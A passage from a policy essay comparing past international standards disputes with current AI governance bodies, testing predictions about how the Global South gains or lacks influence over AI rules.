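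Supporters of early rules answer that some harms will occur before everyone has access to AI. If a model guided an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen, the epidemic would reach Pakistan even if Pakistan had no data centres. Countries with few laboratories and hospital beds would suffer most. If the developer had published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, no one could withdraw the model afterwards because copies would be on thousands of computers. The UN panel also warned that by the time the evidence of a risk is clear, it may be too late to act.

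A short delay would also cost poor countries little. The International Monetary Fund has estimated that AI could, under the right conditions, add about four per cent to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years. Spread evenly, that is 0.4 per cent a year, so three months of extra testing would postpone a gain worth about 0.1 per cent of the region's output. Any delay would cost far more if AI could bring a century's development within a decade, as the World Bank hopes, but that depends on first closing gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills, and testing in California would not widen those gaps.

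The potential loss is greater if the delay never ends for some countries. A rule that withholds a model from everyone until it passes a test applies equally to Karachi and Chicago. A rule that releases it only to approved countries, or lets only a few governments see the tests, does what Dar warned of and puts the whole four per cent at risk. Dar and the Nordic governments could both accept the first rule, so they disagree less than their speeches suggest. They would still have to settle who runs the tests, who sees the results and who can appeal. The Finnish and Norwegian leaders left those questions to an institution that does not exist yet.

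In Geneva, Guterres called for a global system of governance, renewed his appeal for controls on autonomous weapons, and asked for guaranteed access to AI for developing countries. He cannot provide that access himself, because companies own the models and two governments have jurisdiction over most of the computing power.

### Where the South disagrees with itself

The Group of 77 can issue a joint statement on capacity-building because hardly any member opposes receiving help, but its members disagree about rules. President Javier Milei of Argentina objected to giving officials "the power to limit what everyone else can create", an argument closer to Washington's than to Ankara's. Nigeria signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, and three years later it told the General Assembly that it refused to "surrender our technological future to paranoia". The group's governments also differ greatly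 in kind. In a country whose police buy facial recognition, a campaigner may find UNESCO's wording on surveillance more useful than another regional data centre, but cannot count on the government to ask for that wording.

Countries also differ in what they could do with access. India has a software industry that can adapt and train models, and its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, offered AI as part of India's partnership with the rest of the South. For Bangladesh, affordable access means cheap use of systems that others have built, possibly in India. If Indian models and standards spread across South Asia and Africa, smaller countries may exchange one distant supplier for another. SC 42's records already show the difference, with Indian experts editing drafts while most African countries are not members.

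India's choices in 2026 are hard to place in any single camp. In February it persuaded the United States and China to sign its declaration, and it joined Pax Silica the same week. In November it co-sponsored a proposal with China on the ITU's AI work.

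## What do the earlier disputes predict for AI standards?

The disputes at UNESCO, the ITU, ISO and Codex suggest five predictions about AI standards. There are too few cases to prove any of them, and it is easy to fit a rule to disputes whose outcomes are already known. Stating what would prove each prediction wrong makes it more useful.

### If a majority outvotes the main producers, they leave or ignore the result

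In Dubai in 2012, 55 of 144 delegations refused to sign a treaty after the majority insisted on wording they opposed. The EU kept its ban on ractopamine after losing at Codex by two votes. If a definition of "safe" or "responsible" AI were adopted despite American or Chinese objections, the objecting country would probably reject it too. The two countries together have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers.

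No international body has yet adopted such a definition in a contested vote. The closest case was in February 2026, when the General Assembly approved the members of its scientific panel over American opposition. The United States did not walk out. Five months later it sent Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, to the Global Dialogue where the panel presented its report, according to Tanner and colleagues. That counts slightly against the prediction, but the vote decided who would sit on the panel and did not require American companies to change anything.

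Talks on autonomous weapons suggest why such votes are rare. Government experts have met every year since 2017 under a UN convention on conventional weapons. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, reports that they still have not agreed on what counts as a "lethal autonomous weapon system" or as "meaningful human control". The countries most able to deploy such weapons have been the least willing to accept even non-binding commitments. The experts work by consensus, so those countries can block a definition without leaving the talks.

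The prediction would be wrong if a majority at the ITU, ISO or the General Assembly defined a term such as "frontier model" over American or Chinese objections, and three years later the leading developers in the objecting country were using that definition in their published safety tests. Their use of it would not count against the prediction if they adopted it only because a European law or a large customer required it.

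### Seats without money bring membership without influence

The Codex trust fund brought more officials from poor countries to the main meetings but few to the working groups that did much of the drafting. In SC 42, developing countries hold a far larger share of seats than of leadership posts.

Attendance at the Global Dialogue in Geneva looked much better. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. Published participant totals range from 2,200 to more than 4,200, but attendance figures don't show whether anyone used what a government's delegate said. At a workshop straight afterwards, campaigners, academics, officials and company staff, many of them from the South, asked for more openness about how the organisers set the agenda and handled submissions. They also asked what inclusion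 would require beyond "symbolic participation", according to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

In its submission to the Dialogue, ORBICOM (2026), a UNESCO-supported network of university chairs in communication, warned that a few countries and companies control AI, that the South depends on them, and that AI increasingly shapes how information spreads. Much of this resembles Masmoudi's criticism of news agencies in the 1970s. However, the four university chairs behind the document are all in the North, in Lisbon, Montreal, Madrid and Grenoble.

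Some evidence points the other way. El Salvador co-chaired the first Dialogue, and the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* names Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a country of about 50,000 people, as a co-chair for 2027, alongside Jihoon Cha of South Korea. Co-chairs run the consultations and write the summary, which a small state can do with a few good diplomats, but a technical committee needs engineers who can work on one text for three years.

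SC 42's list of project editors is a fair test of the prediction, which would be wrong if, by 2030, people from low- and lower-middle-income countries other than India were editing at least six of the committee's 60 or so projects without outside grants.

### Countries agree on a disputed word by leaving it vague

The drafters of ISO 26000 replaced "sexual orientation" with "personal relationships", and at Tunis governments agreed on an "enhanced cooperation" that nobody defined. AI diplomacy has also produced agreement on vague wording. None of the four main texts that governments adopted between 2021 and early 2026 specifies what a developer must do before releasing a model. The 29 founders of China's new organisation, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, agreed that AI should be "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI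 Cooperation Organization* (2026). COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, a text for the UN climate conference in Türkiye, commits its signatories to AI that is sustainably powered and available to all, but describes its objectives as "voluntary and non-prescriptive" and states that they create no new obligations.

ISO/IEC 42001 is the main exception, because it contains real requirements and still passed its ballots. But those requirements concern a company's policies and reviews, like those in ISO 14001, so the drafters did not have to agree on how safe a model must be.

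A numerical threshold would be harder to interpret in conflicting ways. Many proposals for an AI safety treaty would cover any model trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed these proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found suggested thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. EU law already uses the highest of these figures to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk".

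The prediction is wrong if the United States, China and most of the Group of 77 adopt one such number, or a pass mark in a named test, together with a duty on developers. Guterres asked for something close to this in Geneva. A session co-chair recalled, in a United Nations transcript, that he had stressed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them.

### Demands for control bring promises of aid

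At UNESCO, developing countries sought a new international information order but got a small communication programme. Governments set up a centre that few donors supported instead of adopting the levy on international calls that the Maitland commission proposed. The digital solidarity fund that Senegal proposed also received little support.

The UN has proposed a $3 billion Global Fund for AI, less than the $4.25 billion that Brazil alone plans to spend on AI through 2028. In September 2026, Schoemaker still listed the fund as a proposal and judged that the UN's existing support for delegations was spread thinly. The American fund linked to Pax Silica expects to make three awards of up to $50 million each, or at most $150 million in total. Its first project will track shipments of chips and minerals through Panama's ports, which may help Panama's trade but gives the country no say over any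 AI model.

Some evidence points the other way. Governments put capacity-building first in the consultations before the Dialogue, so aid is often what ministries ask for rather than a consolation prize. China has also provided help without a fund. Experts at a Brookings meeting in July, whom Tanner and colleagues summarise without naming, suggested that this help had come more through open models than through diplomatic commitments. A hospital in Lahore can download such a model and keep using it even if relations with Beijing worsen. But the hospital has no say in what the next model can do, and the experts noted that Chinese developers, under commercial pressure, have begun to release their models in stages.

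The prediction will be wrong if the Global Fund has paid out half of its $3 billion by the end of 2030 and the countries receiving the money have votes on how to spend it.

### A blocked dispute moves to another body

After UNESCO dropped the information order, Tunisia took the wider question of an information society to the ITU, and this led to the summits in Geneva and Tunis. Huawei also took its proposal for new internet protocols to the ITU, although the Internet Engineering Task Force maintains the existing ones.

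Governments that dislike the UN's work on AI now have alternatives. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that at the Pax Silica summit in June, US Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg offered partner countries "innovation sovereignty" instead of a global governance framework. Three weeks later in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping presented China's organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Speakers at the Brookings meeting thought the two countries might also split over standards for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

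But China had not lost a vote at the UN before it founded its organisation. The UN adopted China's 2024 resolution without a vote. Guterres attended the signing in Shanghai and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had announced in 2023. Schoemaker describes it as a body for cooperation that does not make rules. So far it adds to the UN's work on AI without replacing any of it.

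A clearer test will come when a project on agents stalls in SC 42 or at the ITU. The prediction is wrong if the sponsors keep negotiating there and neither China's organisation nor the American partnership has published its own technical specification by 2031.

### Where AI differs from the earlier cases

**China sells the technology.** In the 1970s the Soviet bloc gave the South votes and draft texts, but its news agency, Tass, could not replace Reuters. China can offer AI models, data centres and cameras. If a majority adopted a definition of safe AI that Washington rejected, Chinese companies could build products to fit it and sell them across the South. That possibility weakens the prediction that a standard goes unused when a main producer objects. It also strengthens the prediction about rival bodies, since a rival body with its own technology has something to offer members.

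China is also an AI producer with its own interests. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments held talks on AI in September. If they agreed on limits for frontier models between themselves, the South would face a rule already made, and a majority at the UN could do little to change it.

**The United States is leaving UNESCO but staying in the ITU.** It gave up its vote on UNESCO's texts when it left in 1984, and it is due to leave again at the end of this month. In the ITU, it proposed new wording for the resolution on AI, and members have just re-elected an American secretary-general. A producer country that stays can often block a definition before it reaches a vote, which makes a walkout less likely and vague wording more likely.

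**A few companies hold the most capable AI models**, just as four news agencies dominated world news in the 1970s. But the agencies and publishers mostly campaigned against UNESCO from outside, while AI companies now take part alongside governments. French officials invited the heads of several AI companies to lunch with G7 leaders in June. A commission launched at the ITU in July has about 44 members, including the heads of state of Rwanda, Nigeria and Togo and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft.

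Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, argues that private firms make many of the most important decisions, such as what to build and when to release it. He points out that in the Global Digital Compact, a framework on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in 2024, governments committed to making their own technology laws comply with human rights law but only "called on" companies to respect rights.

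A company can therefore ignore a standard even if its government never leaves the body that wrote it, so standards are more likely to go unused. Funding delegates also buys less influence than it did at Codex, because even a well-briefed official from Nairobi cannot inspect a model that its owner keeps private. Governments can still overrule the companies. The US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 this year, and many members of Pax Silica then sought reassurance that they would keep their access to American models. Aid that consists of access to a foreign company's product can stop without notice.

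**European law and large buyers can enforce a standard without a global vote.** The EU's AI Act relies on standards from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee on AI, JTC 21, had its first standard approved this year. Once the EU has formally recognised such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching parts of the law. The drafters can keep detailed requirements because they do not need Washington's or Beijing's consent. This weakens the prediction that wording will be vague, at least for Europe. It also weakens the prediction that standards will go unused, since a foreign company that wants European customers has good reason to comply.

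The EU's reliance on CEN and CENELEC for AI standards disadvantages countries without influence, because no African, Latin American or South Asian country has a vote in either body. A Kenyan exporter at least has a national body in SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI. The EU can also change its plans, and has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems by 16 months, to December 2027.

**AI changes faster than standards committees work.** ISO and IEC allow 36 months for a standard. At the rate the UN panel reported, the software tasks that AI agents can handle would become 35 to 500 times longer in that time. Computation thresholds also become outdated quickly, and some researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues would revise them every couple of months.

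Committees will probably respond by writing standards for management procedures, which go out of date more slowly than tests, and impatient governments will turn to smaller groups. Both fit the predictions. Constant revision also takes more staff time, which is hardest on small delegations. But an official in Kampala can now use AI to summarise a long draft, compare it with the previous version and write comments in good English. If that becomes routine, money could matter less than it did at Codex.

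**India and Kazakhstan have each worked with both sides.** India belongs to Pax Silica and co-sponsored a proposal on AI with China at the ITU. Kazakhstan joined the American partnership in late June and signed the founding agreement of China's organisation on 16 July. Neither government seems to have found the two commitments incompatible.

India has behaved like this before. It was a leading voice for the information order and later declined to sign the Dubai treaty. Governments that deal with both camps make a hostile Southern majority less likely and the division between rival bodies less clear, which weakens the predictions about outvoted producers and blocked disputes. But they make vague texts more likely, because a government with ties to both sides seldom wants to choose between their definitions.

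### How today's AI bodies compare

The earlier bodies that both North and South accepted mostly avoided outvoting large minorities, gave the South something definite, and limited their own powers.

| Body | Large minority outvoted? | What poorer countries hold by right | Limits on its power |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | No; two states opposed its membership | A co-chair, and members from every UN region | Makes no policy recommendations |
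| Global Dialogue | No; it does not vote on rules | A seat for every state, and a co-chair | Discussion only; one more session |
| SC 42 | No known case | One vote for each national body that is a full ISO or IEC member | Voluntary standards, unless a law or buyer requires them |
| China's organisation | No; only willing states signed | Founding membership for 29 countries | Cooperation, without rule-making |

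The UN's AI panel comes closest to the climate panel, which both sides accept. The secretary-general chose its 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to IT-Online, and it has a three-year mandate. Governments use the climate panel's methods to calculate their emissions, but none yet has to use a method from the AI panel. If the AI panel published a way to measure how often a model gives unsafe medical advice in different languages, for example, health ministries might adopt it without any vote.

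The Global Dialogue resembles the Internet Governance Forum, which is easy to accept because it makes no decisions. Egriselda López, El Salvador's co-chair, said that many states were "eager to finally have a say" in AI governance, according to the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that including everyone gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but is also why it struggles to get beyond the lowest common denominator.

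The next co-chairs have to seek common understandings at the May session in New York, after which the mandate ends. UN members will also review the Global Digital Compact in 2027. Schoemaker wants them to use that review to judge clubs such as Pax Silica by the same expectations as UN bodies, because a club that picks its own members gives outsiders no standing to complain. Pielemeier and colleagues want the UN to encourage participation in standards bodies but not to govern them.

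Companies and buyers use SC 42's best-known standard, but the committee offers poorer countries little beyond a vote. ISO could change this fairly cheaply. For ISO 26000, it paired leaders from richer and poorer countries and raised travel money. It could do something similar at SC 42 when the American chair's term ends in December 2027. Pairing chairs from a richer and a poorer country, with a budget for the poorer country's staff, would give the South the kind of definite gain that helped earlier bargains last.

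China's organisation is the hardest to judge. Its members joined voluntarily, and its founders include several large developing countries. But speakers at the Brookings meeting pointed out that it has no Western members and few African ones, and some saw it as a public relations exercise without clear commitments. Its publicised aims do not cover how members will vote, who will pay, or whether a small member could block something China wants, so it is not yet clear how much say its Southern members will have.

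### Objections to broad participation

An engineer might object that a standard's technical quality matters more than who takes part in writing it. If a test misses a model's ability to help someone make a pathogen, people in Kampala will be in as much danger as people in London, even if all 193 UN member states have endorsed the test. On this view, the nationality of the people who write a test hardly matters if it works. The whole world uses the protocols of the Internet Engineering Task Force, though few of the people who write them come from Africa or Latin America.

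But protocols are easier to check than safety, because testers can see whether two computers exchange data. Scholefield and colleagues report that nobody yet knows how to build AI evaluations that are valid, reliable and comprehensive. Small changes to the wording of a prompt can greatly alter a score. Britain's AI safety institute had warned that its evaluations could not certify a system as safe. Their review dates from March 2025, but the UN panel's July 2026 findings on methods of control were no more reassuring.

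While testing methods remain unsettled, testers who work in Hausa or in a clinic without specialists will find failures that a laboratory in California misses. Someone must also decide how much risk justifies holding a model back, which no measurement can settle. But these points support paying testers in the South more than they support holding larger meetings.

Others want small groups of experts and capable states because such groups act faster. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) proposed splitting the summits that began at Bletchley into two tracks. A core group of countries with advanced AI, along with the leading companies, would work on the most capable systems, while a wider group would discuss how AI could serve the public. The paper has 30 authors, including researchers from Chinese institutes and Google DeepMind. The early summits support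 the proposal. At Seoul in May 2024, six months after Bletchley, leading companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. ISO and IEC take almost that long just to vote on a proposal.

Under the proposal, though, the core group would choose which countries host the summits, and its members would run the committee that suggests whom else to invite. Most Southern governments would take part in discussing benefits but not in setting rules. The early speed was also hard to sustain after the summits turned away from safety at Paris in 2025.

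Chesterman notes that governments began human rights law with broad commitments and deepened them later, although he doubts that AI allows as much time. A small group can reasonably act first against an urgent danger, such as a model that helps to make weapons. It could still publish its methods, allow appeals and keep its rules open to revision without losing much speed.

The most serious objection is that governments often do not speak for their citizens. Gulf states helped remove explicit protection for gay people from ISO 26000, and the Group of 77's joint statement in Geneva left out human rights. If a government that buys facial recognition gains more influence, it could weaken the UNESCO wording that protects the people it watches.

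That is a reason to distrust governments generally. The American proposal for Doha would have prohibited ITU work supporting AI ethics, yet nobody suggests that the United States should lose its seat. Keeping a government out of a committee only leaves the specifications to other countries, and the government can still buy cameras.

ISO 26000 offers a better remedy, because it gave unions, consumers and campaigners their own seats. The Dialogue also admitted such groups, but Pielemeier and colleagues report that organisations proposing side events learned only shortly beforehand whether they had a place, which made travel hard to arrange. A few foundations and projects, including one run by the three authors' organisations, helped pay for experts from the South.

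Authoritarian governments can fill separate seats for civil society with groups they have set up themselves. These seats protect citizens only if unions, journalists and campaigners choose their own representatives and someone other than their government pays for their travel.
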